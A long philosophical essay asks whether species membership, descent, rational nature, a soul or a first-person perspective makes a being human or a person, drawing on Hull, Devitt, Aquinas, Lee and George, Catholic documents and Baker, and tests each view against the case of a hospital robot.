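Hull thought the search had failed because a species, unlike gold, is a historical entity, a view he defended in a 1978 paper. Nitrogen can turn up anywhere and at any time. If seven protons came together by chance in a part of the universe that had never contained nitrogen, they would form a nitrogen nucleus. A species can exist at a given moment only if it, or a species it came from, existed just before, and only if organisms passed on their genes from one to the next. If birds exactly like dodos evolved from pigeons next century, they would be a new species.

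Hull went further and proposed that a species is an individual, spread out in space and time, with organisms as its parts, much as cells are parts of a body. Cells as different as a nerve cell and a skin cell belong to the same body because of how they are connected and where they came from. Roughley thinks *Homo sapiens* is a good candidate for an individual in this sense, since its parts hold together by interbreeding, recognising one another and communicating.

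### Devitt's defence of inner essences

In *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism*, Michael Devitt (2008) rejects this consensus and argues that a species has an essence that is at least partly an inner and mostly genetic property of its members. He starts from the generalisations that biologists make about the bodies and behaviour of species, such as that the Indian rhinoceros has one horn. The ancestors of today's rhinos and the pressures they lived under explain this historically, but they don't explain how a particular calf grows a single horn. Something in the calf must bring that about, and since the generalisation holds for nearly all calves of the species, nearly all of them must have some such property. Devitt identifies this underlying property with at least part of what it is to be an Indian rhinoceros.

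Devitt adds that it is informative to say that an animal has one horn because it is an Indian rhinoceros. This would be puzzling if being an Indian rhinoceros were only a matter of ancestry. He has a point, and his opponents partly concede it. Roughley accepts that a purely genealogical human nature would not itself explain what humans are like, though it might convey explanations that refer to their ancestors' properties.

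Kronfeldner and colleagues reply that Devitt infers an essence as the best explanation of why members of a species resemble one another, but that common descent explains this better, by producing a family resemblance. In a large family, some members have the grandfather's nose, others have his chin, and a few have neither, and explaining their resemblance does not require a hidden feature that they all share.

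Devitt could accept this and loosen the essence to permit a range of genetic variation, but then something has to determine the range. Grant Ramsey says in *Human Nature* that a rhinoceros calf born without a horn still belongs to its mother's species, unless it is founding a new one. The same would be true of a calf with any other unusual feature, as long as its parents were rhinoceroses. If the permitted range includes whatever variation appears among the offspring of rhinoceroses, then ancestry determines which animals are rhinoceroses, and the genetic property only summarizes the results.

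A property can also explain what members of a group are like without making them members. Most Finns speak Finnish because of something in their brains, but a Finnish citizen who has never learned the language is still a Finn.

Much of the later dispute concerns what biologists' definitions of "species" are meant to explain. Most are relational. One, for instance, counts a group as a species if its members breed with one another and not with outsiders. Devitt says that such a definition explains what makes a group a species, rather than a genus or a variety, but not what makes an organism a member of a particular species. The distinction is real, but it may not help him much. If a group is a species because its members interbreed, it is hard to see how an animal could belong to the group without being connected to the others by breeding or birth.

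Devitt has since answered his critics several times, including in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* (Devitt, 2021), which addresses the objections that his view conflicts with biological variation and adds needless metaphysics to biology. His 2023 book gives history a larger role. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biological Essentialism*, the book holds that the essence of each species is partly intrinsic and partly historical, and that the historical part depends on the intrinsic essences of earlier organisms. A review in BJPS Review of Books, *Michael Devitt, Biological Essentialism*, rejects as unsupportable the claim that all the groups in Linnaeus's classification are kinds with essences, and adds that Linnaeus himself regarded his scheme as artificial.

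If Devitt is right, the nurse's robot lacks the human essence because it has no genes. But he concludes that there must be some genetic property without identifying it, so she still couldn't say what the essence is. She also couldn't say why it should matter.

Travis Dumsday argues that the essence of any kind of organism must be at least partly internal, because whatever makes something an organism at all, such as the way its parts work together, is internal to it. Kronfeldner and colleagues object that "human nature" has always referred to one species, not to organisms in general. Dumsday's argument does identify something inside the nurse that the robot may lack, but all other organisms, including oak trees, have it too.

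### Being human by descent

One could also drop the assumption that an essence must be internal to the thing that has it. Okasha does this when he says that biologists identify species as "particular chunks of the genealogical nexus", a phrase Devitt quotes in *Historical Biological Essentialism* (2018) as a statement of the view he opposes. On this account, an organism is human because of a relational property, its connection by reproduction to other organisms on one branch of the tree of life. The main condition, for which Roughley cites Maria Kronfeldner's 2018 book, is that members of the species produced the organism by sexual reproduction.

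Ramsey explains the idea with a tree onto which a gardener has grafted branches from several kinds of fruit tree. A fruit on this tree is a pear because it grew on the pear branch, not because of its shape, taste or speckled skin. A small round fruit on that branch is still a pear, though a strange one, and a fruit that tastes just like a pear is a strange apple if it grew on the apple branch. Shape and taste are usually very good evidence of which branch a fruit came from. Similarly, two legs and the power of speech are good evidence that something is human, but they aren't what makes it human.

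The biological criterion includes the people whom every list of capacities left out. Newborns, people in comas and people with advanced dementia all have human parents, and no illness or injury changes that. Being human in this sense is also not a matter of degree, and as Ramsey says, the least moral human is still a human.

But the definition "born of humans" uses the word "human", so by itself it explains nothing to someone who doesn't already know which beings are human. It also seems to imply that humans have always existed, since every human would need human parents, who would need human parents in turn. Ramsey notes that a strict rule of this kind would prevent new species from arising.

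Specifying where the branch begins solves both problems. The ancestry of the people now in the hospital can be traced back to the population that split from its nearest relatives. The species consists of that population and its descendants, up to any later split. This definition does not use the word "human" or require an endless series of human parents. It does need a starting point, because the same line of descent, traced back far enough, includes fish.

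Biologists disagree about which event counts as the split, and no line separates the last non-human mother from the first human child. Nobody knows when or how the species will end either, and Roughley concludes that a complete statement of what individuates *Homo sapiens* is not yet available. Still, everyone in the hospital except the robot clearly falls within the definition, just as some people are plainly bald although nobody can say how many hairs one must lose.

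### Beings without human ancestors

In 1978, Hull imagined that scientists make an organism in a laboratory and that it has offspring with humans born in the usual way. He suggested that the organism might belong to the human species, even without human parents, because it has become part of the species' network of mating and reproduction. By this criterion, an organism is human if it descends from humans or takes part in their breeding community.

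Suppose that chemists assemble a woman from simple molecules, using a genome they wrote, and that she later has children with a human man. Hull's suggestion implies that she is human. Yet her internal makeup was the same the day before she conceived her first child, when she had neither human parents nor human offspring. If having a child made her human, then a change in her family relations changed her species without changing her internal makeup. One could avoid this by saying that the ability to have children with humans is enough. But then a sterile woman made in the same laboratory would not be human, although a sterile woman with human parents would be.

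These results are strange but not contradictory. Biologists use the idea of a species to track how populations change over generations, and for that purpose it matters whether an organism contributes to the population. The children are less of a problem. Having one parent in a species isn't always enough to belong to it. A mule, for example, has a horse for a mother and a donkey for a father but belongs to neither species. But mules are nearly always sterile, whereas the laboratory woman's children can have children with anyone else in town, and within a few generations nobody could separate her descendants from the rest.

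The woman is artificial because chemists made her by design. If she is also human, then an artificial being can be human, and the criterion of descent fails the strong form of the exclusion test. A defender of the criterion can drop Hull's extra clause and insist on human parents. No artificial being could then be human, but only because artificial beings are by definition not born. The nurse would be right that no improved model of her robot could be human, but she could have worked this out from the meanings of the words alone.

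In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a case with no designer, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact replica of him. Suppose that lightning creates a replica of the nurse in the same way. The replica walks to the hospital and starts the night shift. It has her fingerprints, genome and blood group, it seems to remember her childhood, and a surgeon operating on it would find nothing unusual.

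If being human depended only on inner structure, a woman made by chance would be human, just as a gas made by chance can be nitrogen. The criterion of descent excludes her because she has no parents. Devitt's later view probably excludes her too, because she lacks the historical part of the essence. So the criterion that best fits evolutionary biology says she is not human, even though no medical test could distinguish her from a woman who is.

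A biologist need not accept this as a refutation of the criterion, though some people will, just as she need not accept that a dodo assembled by lightning would bring the species back. One compromise is to follow philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and John Dupré, who argue that biologists have several legitimate concepts of species, suited to different purposes, and that not all of them depend on genealogy. A pharmacist choosing a dose for the replica should certainly treat it as human, while a geneticist reconstructing the history of the population should leave it out. But the nurse's purpose was to find out how people ought to have treated her colleague, which is not much like the pharmacist's purpose or the geneticist's.

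### Human nature without a criterion

Hull went further and concluded from the failure of inner essences that there is no such thing as human nature. Ramsey reduces Hull's argument to two premises, that the human species has no essence and that a nature is an essence, from which it follows that the human species has no nature. Ramsey accepts the first premise but denies that a nature has to be an essence. Several other philosophers have done the same, and their accounts of human nature contain a good deal of information about what people are like.

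Edouard Machery's version is the simplest. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. His examples are walking on two legs, care for children by both parents, fear at unexpected noises and the capacity to speak. Describing human nature is rather like writing a bird's entry in a field guide. Machery reverses Aristotle's view that humans are alike because they have a common nature. He says that humans have a nature because so many generalisations about them are true.

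On Machery's account, a property can belong to human nature even though some humans lack it and other animals have it, and there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks it. A property can also stop being part of human nature. According to Roughley, Machery holds that this happened to dark skin about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied.

Machery considers the complaint that this is a "Canada-dry" notion of human nature, which looks like the real thing but isn't, since it neither defines humans nor sets them apart. He answers that it still serves some of the same purposes as the older notion. To call a trait part of human nature is to claim that it is common, that evolution explains it, and that culture alone does not. He counts shame as part of human nature because it is probably a modified form of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes.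 He excludes the belief that water is wet because people simply learn it. But generations of humans have changed the surroundings in which their children learn and in which later generations evolve, so it can be difficult to say which traits come from evolution and which from social learning.

Ramsey objects to dividing traits into those that belong to human nature and those that do not, which he calls the "trait bin" approach. He proposes looking instead at how traits go together over human lives. For example, people exposed to benzene are more likely to develop cancer, and people who were abused as children may be more likely to be aggressive towards their own children. On Ramsey's account, such patterns belong to human nature even if they appear in only some lives. His account can therefore include unusual people whom Machery's leaves out, but the lives from which he draws the patterns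 must already be human.

Other philosophers use the term "human nature" for the causes of these traits. Richard Samuels argues that it consists of the mechanisms that produce typical human psychology, including the early development of the nervous system, the systems for vision and memory, and the ways children learn. This account explains more than a list of traits does. For instance, two people with the same mechanisms for acquiring language can speak different languages because they heard different speech. But a person is still human if one of these mechanisms fails, and a machine might have a memory system that works in much the same way.

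Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz define human nature, in the explanatory sense, as the whole system of genes, chemical controls on genes, and surroundings that supports human development, so it includes causes outside the body. A newborn's brain, for example, is less than 30 per cent of its adult size and grows as fast during the first year as it did before birth, while the child can already see and hear the people around it. The zoologist Adolf Portmann compared the care that infants need during this period to a "social uterus". If he was right, other people's care partly explains how a human adult turns out, and a theory limited to causes inside the child would be incomplete.

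The system that Griffiths and Stotz describe can change radically over time and supports very different lives. Kim Sterelny, whose views are close to theirs, thinks it would be better to stop talking about human nature. One reason to keep the term is that people will go on using it to support moral and political claims, and an accurate account of the causes may correct the false biology behind some of them. Still, researchers have to know which organisms are human before they can study the system that supports their development. For example, a robot raised in a family would have a human upbringing but would not be a human organism.

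Richard Boyd comes closest to restoring the old kind of essence. In 1999 he proposed that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some of them help produce the others, or because underlying mechanisms keep producing them all. His examples include storms, galaxies and capitalism, but he thinks species are the best ones. Humans resemble one another because they inherit genes from the same population, develop in similar ways and live in surroundings that earlier humans have shaped. Ancestry therefore helps explain why the traits occur together, and the essence of a species can include facts about its environment as well as its members.

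Unlike the list of five traits, Boyd's account explains why the traits on a list belong together. But no single property in the cluster is necessary, and Samuels points out that the account does not provide conditions for belonging to a species. A rule that anything with enough of the clustered traits is human would supply them, but choosing the threshold would cause the same trouble as before. The only way to avoid this would be to give ancestry enough weight to decide the matter by itself, which would make descent the criterion.

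### Descent and the four tests

Descent is therefore the best biological criterion for being human, and it does better than any of the capacities on the list of traits. It covers every patient on the ward, including those who cannot think or speak, without assuming anything about what they could have become. It excludes the hospital robot and every current AI system, and requiring human parents would exclude all artificial beings. One can also state it without the word "human", by pointing to some people and describing a branch of a family tree.

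But the criterion does well on coverage because it ignores what a being is like, which makes it hard to see why it should matter to how anyone treats that being. Suppose the nurse and her replica both burn a hand on a steriliser. They have the same nerves and the same injury. If feeling depends on the present state of the body, they are in the same pain, and the replica's lack of ancestors seems a poor reason to leave her burn undressed.

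Someone who thinks that human ancestry gives a being a higher moral status has to explain why ancestry matters. Origins do sometimes matter, for reasons that can be stated. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, and money would stop working if anyone could print it. Parents owe things to their own child that they don't owe to a child who looks just like her, because they have made themselves responsible for that particular child. Hull asked for an explanation of this sort in 1986, when he wrote that people who try to show that all humans are essentially the same might do better to explain why humans must be the same to have human rights.

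A defender of biology might say that descent matters because of something that usually comes with it. S. Matthew Liao, for example, has proposed that the genetic basis for moral agency gives humans their moral status. That would at least connect human biology with a capacity that people already think important. But the nurse's replica has the same genes as she does. If those genes determine moral status, the replica has the same status as the nurse, although it has no human ancestors.

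## A rational nature, a soul or a first-person point of view

Every patient in the hospital is of human descent, but that is not an obvious reason to treat them well. The ability to reason seems like a good ground for respect, but some of the patients lack it. An old answer to both problems is that all human beings have a rational nature, whether or not they can use their reason. On this view, a newborn is a rational being who cannot reason yet, and the man in the coma is a rational being whose injury prevents him from reasoning. The nurse's robot would have no rational nature, even though it talks sensibly.

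### Boethius and Aquinas

The usual definition of a person comes from Boethius. In the sixth century, as the National Catholic Register's *‘Dignitas Infinita’ and the Roots of Human Dignity* notes, he defined a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". He needed the definition for a dispute about how Christ could be one person with two natures. A substance is something that exists in its own right, like a dog but not its bark. "Rational" describes the substance's nature rather than its current thinking, so the definition can include people who are asleep.

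Thomas Aquinas adopted the definition in the thirteenth century and joined it to Aristotle's account of the soul as the form of a living body, the organisation that makes some matter a living thing of a certain kind. A plant's soul enables it to feed and grow, and an animal's soul also enables it to perceive. Aquinas argued that a human being has a single soul, responsible for digestion, hearing and understanding alike. On this view, the man in the coma has a rational soul for as long as his body lives, because he has no other soul to keep it alive. Aquinas did not think of the soul as a separate being that occupies a body, and he wrote that he was not identical to his soul.

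Yet Aquinas believed that an embryo first lives as a plant does, then as an animal does, and that God gives it a rational soul only once its body is ready. Jason Eberl, a contemporary Thomist, argues that Aquinas would have put this moment much earlier if he had known modern embryology, because the embryo directs its own development towards a brain from very early. Robert Pasnau, another scholar of Aquinas, thinks the later date fits Aquinas's principles better. Both men accept the definition of a person, so it doesn't settle when the rational soul arrives.

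Aquinas also held that the human soul survives death, and he argued for this philosophically. He reasoned that the intellect can know the natures of all bodies, and that if it were a bodily thing, its own nature would interfere with this knowledge, just as a feverish man with something bitter on his tongue can't taste what is sweet. The argument assumes that a mind works rather like a tongue, but a brain might be more like a paper book, which can describe paper accurately.

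In 1992 the American philosopher James Ross gave a more exact argument that understanding is not physical. He drew on an example of Kripke's, an invented operation that matches addition until the numbers get large:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than N; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5.

Suppose an operation gives the same results as addition for numbers below N, and N is so large that a pocket calculator will wear out before anyone enters a number that big. Everything the calculator ever does fits both operations. Its circuits don't determine which one it performs either, because whatever they would do with larger numbers, someone could describe it as correct addition or as a faulty attempt at the other operation. Ross concluded that no physical process really adds. He thought that people do add, so their understanding cannot be wholly physical, and no machine will have it.

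If Ross is right, the nurse has the strong claim she needs. His argument is weakest where it deals with people. Kripke used the example to ask what made it true that he had always meant addition, and he found nothing in his past behaviour or his experience that settled it. Ross replies that denying that people add would make nonsense of mathematics and logic. Even if he is right about that, whatever makes it true that a child adds, perhaps years of correction by people who care about the answer, might also make it true that a machine does.

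### An embryo, a sleeper and a stone

Aristotle remarked in *On the Soul* that people call someone a knower in several senses. Any human being, unlike a stone, is a knower in the sense that humans are the sort of thing that learns. A woman who has learned to read is a knower in a second sense, even when she is asleep. She is a knower in the fullest sense when she is recognising the letter A.

Modern defenders of a rational nature rely on Aristotle's idea that a being can have a capacity merely because of the sort of thing it is. *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject* (Lee, 2017) gives the example of Jane, an eighteen-year-old student who says she can run a marathon, meaning that she could do it after eight or ten weeks of training. Lee calls this a radical capacity, or root capacity, as opposed to one that she could exercise immediately. A sleeping patient can reason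 as soon as someone wakes her. An embryo can't, but with food, shelter and time it will develop itself to the stage where it can. An unborn cat will never reach that stage, and a stone doesn't develop itself at all.

Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, argue that having a rational nature gives every human being full moral worth. They first reject any criterion that comes in degrees. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being matters morally if it can suffer or enjoy things. Lee and George reply that if a child had a toothache and a young rat had a slightly worse one, Singer would have to treat the rat first. They add that, by his criterion, people with richer mental lives would matter more than others, and quote Richard Arneson's remark that a creative genius has more complex interests than an average Joe. In their view, a being either has a rational nature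 or does not, so nobody can have more of it than anyone else.

Lee and George also argue that people value the child herself, not her attributes. If she were only a vehicle for something valuable, her parents could rightly kill her whenever this would let them have two children later. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to maximize the valuable attribute, but many people who care about attributes do not want that. They can say that a being with self-awareness has a right to live, and that creating a second one does not make up for killing the first. Lee and George concede that one can, without contradiction, value the person herself because of attributes she might have lacked. They only think it simpler to hold that what has worth and what gives it worth are the same thing.

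Lee's main argument is that a capacity one can exercise immediately is just a later stage of the root capacity. Reserving basic rights for beings at the later stage therefore means treating individuals of the same kind in radically different ways because of a difference in degree, which Lee thinks is unjust. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, had pointed out that Jimmy Carter was a potential president at the age of six, which gave him no claim to command the army. Lee could answer that other people confer the presidency but not the right to life. But a difference in degree can matter a great deal. An embryo grows gradually into a child who can feel pain, and anyone who thinks that rights protect beings with experiences has a non-arbitrary reason to care about that change.

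Lee has a better case, in which he imagines a brain disease that puts him in a coma and destroys all his memories and skills. His doctors are certain that he will wake up and relearn everything, starting with how to walk. Killing him in the meantime would obviously be wrong, and his past thoughts can't be the reason, because none of them will come back. Lee explains that the killer would deprive him of his whole future as a rational being.

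That explanation works for patients who have such a future. George and Tollefsen hold that a person with advanced Alzheimer's disease also keeps her rational nature, although she will not recover. Lee's imaginary coma does not show that it would be wrong to kill her. A defender of her rights has to appeal to the kind of being she is, but some philosophers deny that an individual's status should depend on its kind.

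### What the Catholic documents argue

The Catholic Church teaches a version of this view. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, distinguishes four senses of "dignity". A person has ontological dignity simply because she exists and because God wills, creates and loves her, and she cannot lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom. Social dignity concerns living conditions, as when someone calls extreme poverty undignified, and existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives, for instance during a serious illness. *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) again distinguishes four senses.

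The distinctions help with a disagreement inside the tradition. Aquinas wrote that a sinner loses his human dignity, while Pope John Paul II wrote that not even a murderer loses his personal dignity. *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, in The New Atlantis, calls the contrast striking. Both men can be right if Aquinas meant moral dignity and the pope meant ontological dignity.

The Dicastery says that people can recognise the dignity of every human being by reason alone, and it argues for this partly on philosophical grounds. It uses Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and understands "rational" broadly to include loving, choosing and the bodily functions connected with them. It then argues that if dignity depended on a person's ability to understand and act freely, someone would have to judge who had enough of that ability, and such judgments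 vary and can be arbitrary. It concludes that membership of the human species must be the only prerequisite for dignity.

Plenty of history supports the worry about who would do the judging. But the argument shows only that people have good reason to treat dignity as unconditional, not that it is. Courts presume that defendants are innocent for similar reasons, even though some are guilty.

The other part of the case rests on revelation, because its convictions could not be reached by examining human beings. The Dicastery names the convictions that God made human beings in his image, that he became human in Christ, and that he calls them to live with him for ever. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) likewise describes human dignity as the result of a free gift, not something that people have built or acquired.

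David Gelernter, a computer scientist who wrote for the same volume as Lee and George, thinks the "human dignity" of bioethics is the old idea of human sanctity with the religion taken out. In his view, removing the religion also removed the justification, which was that God made humans in his own image, and left dignity as a bare assertion. This criticism seems fair to writers who appeal to dignity without defining it, but less fair to Lee and George, who say what dignity depends on without mentioning God. Still, one may doubt that a capacity somebody will never use can supply the justification Gelernter thinks is missing.

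*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, argues that the word "intelligence" is misleading when applied to AI. Engineers judge a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. In the two offices' view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through a body and a personal history, including experiences such as illness, reconciliation and seeing a sunset. They call AI "a tool, not a person", and say it has no body, conscience or openness to truth and goodness and can only simulate empathy.

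Some of these claims are about present AI, such as that it "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and a new system might overturn them. Others also cover future AI, such as the denial that any AI application can genuinely feel empathy. The nurse's robot has a body and ten years of history on the ward, so at least the remarks about bodies and experience don't apply to it.

An unborn child has no friendships and cannot follow her conscience either, yet the two offices say that her dignity is intact, because a person's worth does not depend on her skills. So a machine cannot lack dignity just because it lacks these things. The difference has to be that the child has a nature directed towards friendship and conscience and the machine does not, but this claim needs its own argument.

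### Why an artefact might have no nature

In his *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished natural things from artifacts by whether they have a source of change and rest within themselves. An acorn grows into an oak without anyone shaping it, but a bed has such a source only because of what it is made from. Aristotle borrowed an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would grow into a tree and not another bed. The wood has a nature, while the bed is an arrangement that a carpenter imposed on it to give people somewhere to sleep.

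Applied to machines, the argument has four steps.

1. A thing has a nature of its own only if the source of its characteristic activity lies within it.
2. The parts of a machine have natures, but their arrangement and purpose come from its makers.
3. So the machine as a whole has no nature of its own.
4. A root capacity belongs to a being by nature, so a machine has no root capacity for reason, whatever it can do.

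Kant made a similar contrast in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch doesn't replace its own missing parts. A tree's leaves, by contrast, feed the branches that grew them. The Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education come close to the second step when they say that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans assigned them, even when the systems learn by themselves and pursue those goals in ways nobody can reconstruct.

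Assigned goals can't support the conclusion by themselves. People bred retrievers for a purpose and trained this one to guide a blind man, and the dog still has its own nature. So the argument has to depend on how a machine is put together, and on that point it fits the hospital robot rather well, because a gearbox in a drawer does nothing to become part of a robot. This also makes the open panel relevant evidence, since it lets the nurse see that someone assembled the robot.

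But it is still unclear why something people assembled from parts couldn't reason. According to the argument, the robot lacks the root capacity for reason, yet it appears to have a developed one. A defender could reply that the robot only appears to reason and that only its parts are doing anything, but then he needs an argument like Ross's about what physical processes cannot do. Otherwise he must accept that a being can reason without a rational nature, and explain why the nature matters more than the reasoning.

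### Artificial beings that grow

The argument also depends on how the artificial being came about. The woman whom the chemists assembled breathed, healed and had children like anyone else. She has a nature by Aristotle's test, because the source of these activities is now inside her. Aquinas should agree, since he wrote in his discussion of whether bread is a mere artefact that people can make things with a substantial form, even frogs and snakes, by using natural powers. If the woman has a rational nature, an artificial being can have one.

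Present AI systems are a less clear case. A language model's training is a little like growth, but engineers start and stop it, and the finished model doesn't feed, repair or reproduce itself. Boethius's definition also requires an individual substance, and it is hard to say what the individual is when the same file of numbers can run on thousands of computers at once. It could be the file, a running copy or a single conversation, but none of these is an individual in quite the way a dog or a woman is. The hospital robot is a closer match because it has one body and works one shift.

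Suppose the company sells a seed that grows into a robot. Buried in soil that contains the right metals, it builds itself a small body and later a larger one. It replaces its worn parts, learns to talk from the family next door, and eventually makes seeds that grow into other robots. Aristotle said that a buried bed would not produce another bed, but this robot does reproduce its own kind. Calling it a heap of parts obeying the laws of physics does not distinguish it from an oak, which a critic of Aristotle would describe the same way. The artefact argument therefore applies to the kind of machines people have built so far, but not to every artificial being.

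A Thomist can answer that growth isn't enough. Aquinas thought that God creates each child's rational soul directly and that parents do not produce it, so the seed might grow into something that moves and talks but has no rational soul. Alan Turing considered a similar theological objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought it limited God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain. People who built a thinking machine would then be in the same position as parents, who provide a home for a soul that God creates.

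Turing doubted that theological arguments were worth much, but his answer is serious for people who accept them. If God gives a rational soul to every human body that is ready for one, believers need a reason to think he would refuse it to a non-human body that was equally ready. The three convictions in *Dignitas Infinita* concern human beings and do not settle this question.

### Checking for a root capacity

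Someone who doubts Jane's claim about the marathon can test it by training her. The critic asks what evidence there could be that a child has a root capacity for reason if a genetic condition prevented her brain from ever developing the structures needed for thought. No treatment will bring out her reason, and nothing in her development was ever leading towards it.

Defenders reply that people make judgments of this kind all the time. A puppy born without working eyes is blind, while a stone, which can't see either, is not. Doctors say that the child has an impairment, but nobody says that of a healthy rabbit, even though it will never do arithmetic. These judgments compare an individual with what is normal for its kind, and they seem sensible. Defenders do not, however, attribute a rational nature to everything with human cells and a heartbeat. Lee and the theologian Germain Grisez argued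 in 2012 that after the death of the whole brain the body is no longer a human being, because it has lost even the root capacity for sentience.

This is a reasonable reply, but it changes what "root capacity" means. Lee explained the term with an embryo that is already developing itself towards reason, a process biologists can look for. The impaired child has no such process. She has a root capacity only in the sense that she belongs to a kind whose healthy members reason, and her kind is identified by her parents. So if a root capacity is a process inside the individual, some humans lack it. Defining it by membership of a kind includes all humans, but only because biology already determines who is human.

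The second meaning also has an odd consequence for the robots that grow from seeds. If they have a nature and most of them reason, then a robot that grew defective and never spoke would also have a root capacity for reason, and everyone would owe it the same respect they owe the others.

### Angels and visitors from other planets

A rational nature is also not specifically human, since Aquinas's angels have one too. Lee and George accept this, and write that if people discovered rational beings from another planet, those beings would deserve full moral respect. In their view, belonging to the human species guarantees full moral worth, but only because every member has a rational nature. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith instead makes species membership the only prerequisite for dignity, though it was answering people who deny dignity to the unborn and the disabled, not considering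 rational beings from other planets.

A Thomist can say that the human essence is to be a rational animal, and that angels lack it because they are not animals. This makes the essence unique to humans, but dignity then comes from the rational part, which humans share with angels. Aquinas would therefore not have thought less of an angel for lacking the human essence.

Kant set out moral principles for all rational beings in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), and in later lectures he imagined some on another planet who could think only out loud. He held that rational beings have dignity because they can act on a moral law they give themselves. He also held that no observation can prove anyone is free in this way, because everything people observe has causes. But a being that has to decide what to do must think of itself as free while it decides, and Kant thought this made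 it free for practical purposes.

If so, to settle the matter the nurse would have to know whether her colleague ever faced a decision as its own to make. Looking at circuits or family trees would not be enough.

### The first-person perspective

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in *Persons and Bodies* (2000) that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself without using a name or description. John Perry had shown in 1979 how such thoughts differ from others. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own trolley. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the bag only when he learned that he was the one making it.

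Baker compared a person and her body to a statue and its marble. The statue and the marble are in the same place and weigh the same, but the marble existed before the statue and could outlast it. Similarly, a human body constitutes a person without being identical to her. She is a person because she has a first-person perspective, whatever her body is made of, so the definition does not exclude a being made of silicon.

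Newborns are a difficulty because they do not wonder about themselves. Baker answered that they have a rudimentary first-person perspective, since they are conscious and can act on what they perceive. Dogs and chimpanzees also have one, but she did not count them as persons. She said newborns differ because they belong to a kind whose members normally develop the full perspective. Like Lee and George, she therefore relies on facts about the kind to include individuals whose own abilities would not qualify them. Her view still leaves out early embryos, and it is hard to see how it could include someone who has permanently lost all consciousness.

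Baker had argued earlier, in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), that computers lack a first-person perspective. To act, one must form intentions, and an intention is a thought about what one will do oneself. A computer can have a label for itself, but Baker thought it refers to itself only in the way it refers to anything else. If robot 7 reports "I have a fault", the message may mean only that robot 7 has a fault.

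The difference she describes is real, as Perry's sugar example shows, but Perry showed he had realized the sugar was his by stopping to fix the bag, and the hospital robot would do the same. A system that has learned from human writing will say "I" fluently whether or not it has a perspective, so what it says about itself is weak evidence either way.

Margaret Archer, a British sociologist, adopted Baker's idea but was more open to counting robots as persons. She and Andrea Maccarini edited *What Is Essential to Being Human?* (2021), a Routledge volume whose subtitle asks whether AI robots could share it. Archer held that a person needs a first-person perspective, the ability to reflect on her own situation, and things she cares about, and that none of these requires a human body. She imagined an AI assistant that works closely with a scientist and has to keep track of its own tasks and mistakes.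 She suggested that it might in time develop a perspective on its work and come to care how the research turned out.

Her example makes it plausible that a useful assistant would need a detailed record of itself. As with Baker's robot 7, we can ask whether that record would amount to a point of view, and more collaboration doesn't obviously answer the question. Still, if Archer is right about what persons are, no general argument excludes the nurse's colleague from being one, and whether it was one depends only on what went on inside it.

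### Olson's human animals

Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, thinks that Baker was wrong about what we are. In *The Human Animal* (1997) he argued that each of us is an animal, and that an animal is a person for part of its life, much as it may be a student or an athlete. The animal sitting in a reader's chair has the reader's brain, so presumably it thinks the reader's thoughts. If the reader is not that animal, two beings are thinking every thought, and it is hard to see how the reader could know which one they are. Olson concludes that it is simpler to say the reader is the animal. Baker replied that the animal thinks only because it constitutes a person who thinks, so the animal and the person are not two thinkers, just as a statue and the marble that constitutes it are not two statues.

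Lee and George (2007) agree with Olson that human beings are animals and last as long as the animal does, but they add that these animals are essentially rational and free, so each is a person for its whole life. Baker, Olson, and Lee and George could agree about the brain scans of a woman whose dementia has permanently destroyed her awareness and still disagree about what has happened to her. Baker's definition suggests that the person is gone, though her body is alive. Olson would say that the woman is still there but is no longer a person, while Lee and George would say that she is still there and still a person.

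On Olson's view, the nurse's essence is to be an animal, which her robot colleague certainly was not. But the view is also consistent with the robot having been a person for ten years, just as the nurse has been one for most of her life. If what she owed her human colleagues depended on their being persons, she may have owed the robot the same.

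## The human form of life as a standard

A hospital sends a speech therapist to a man who has lost his speech after a stroke, but not to a goldfish, which can't speak either. Defenders of a rational nature made a similar comparison between a blind puppy and a stone, and took it as evidence of a root capacity in each individual. Some followers of Aristotle think the comparison holds without appeal to such a capacity. In their view, a human essence is a description of how human beings live, and they use it to judge how well a human life is going, not to decide who counts as human.

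### Aristotle's function argument

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the human good in the function (*ergon*), or characteristic work, of human beings. His argument has five steps.

1. If a kind of thing has a function, a good thing of that kind performs it well. A lyre player's function is to play the lyre, and a good lyre player's is to play it well.
2. Human beings have a function simply as human beings.
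3. That function must be special to them, so it can't be feeding and growing, which plants also do, or perceiving, which horses and oxen also do.
4. What remains is a life of action that involves reason.
5. So the human good is to act with reason and to do it well, which means in accordance with virtue.

He adds that this takes a complete life, since one swallow does not make a spring.

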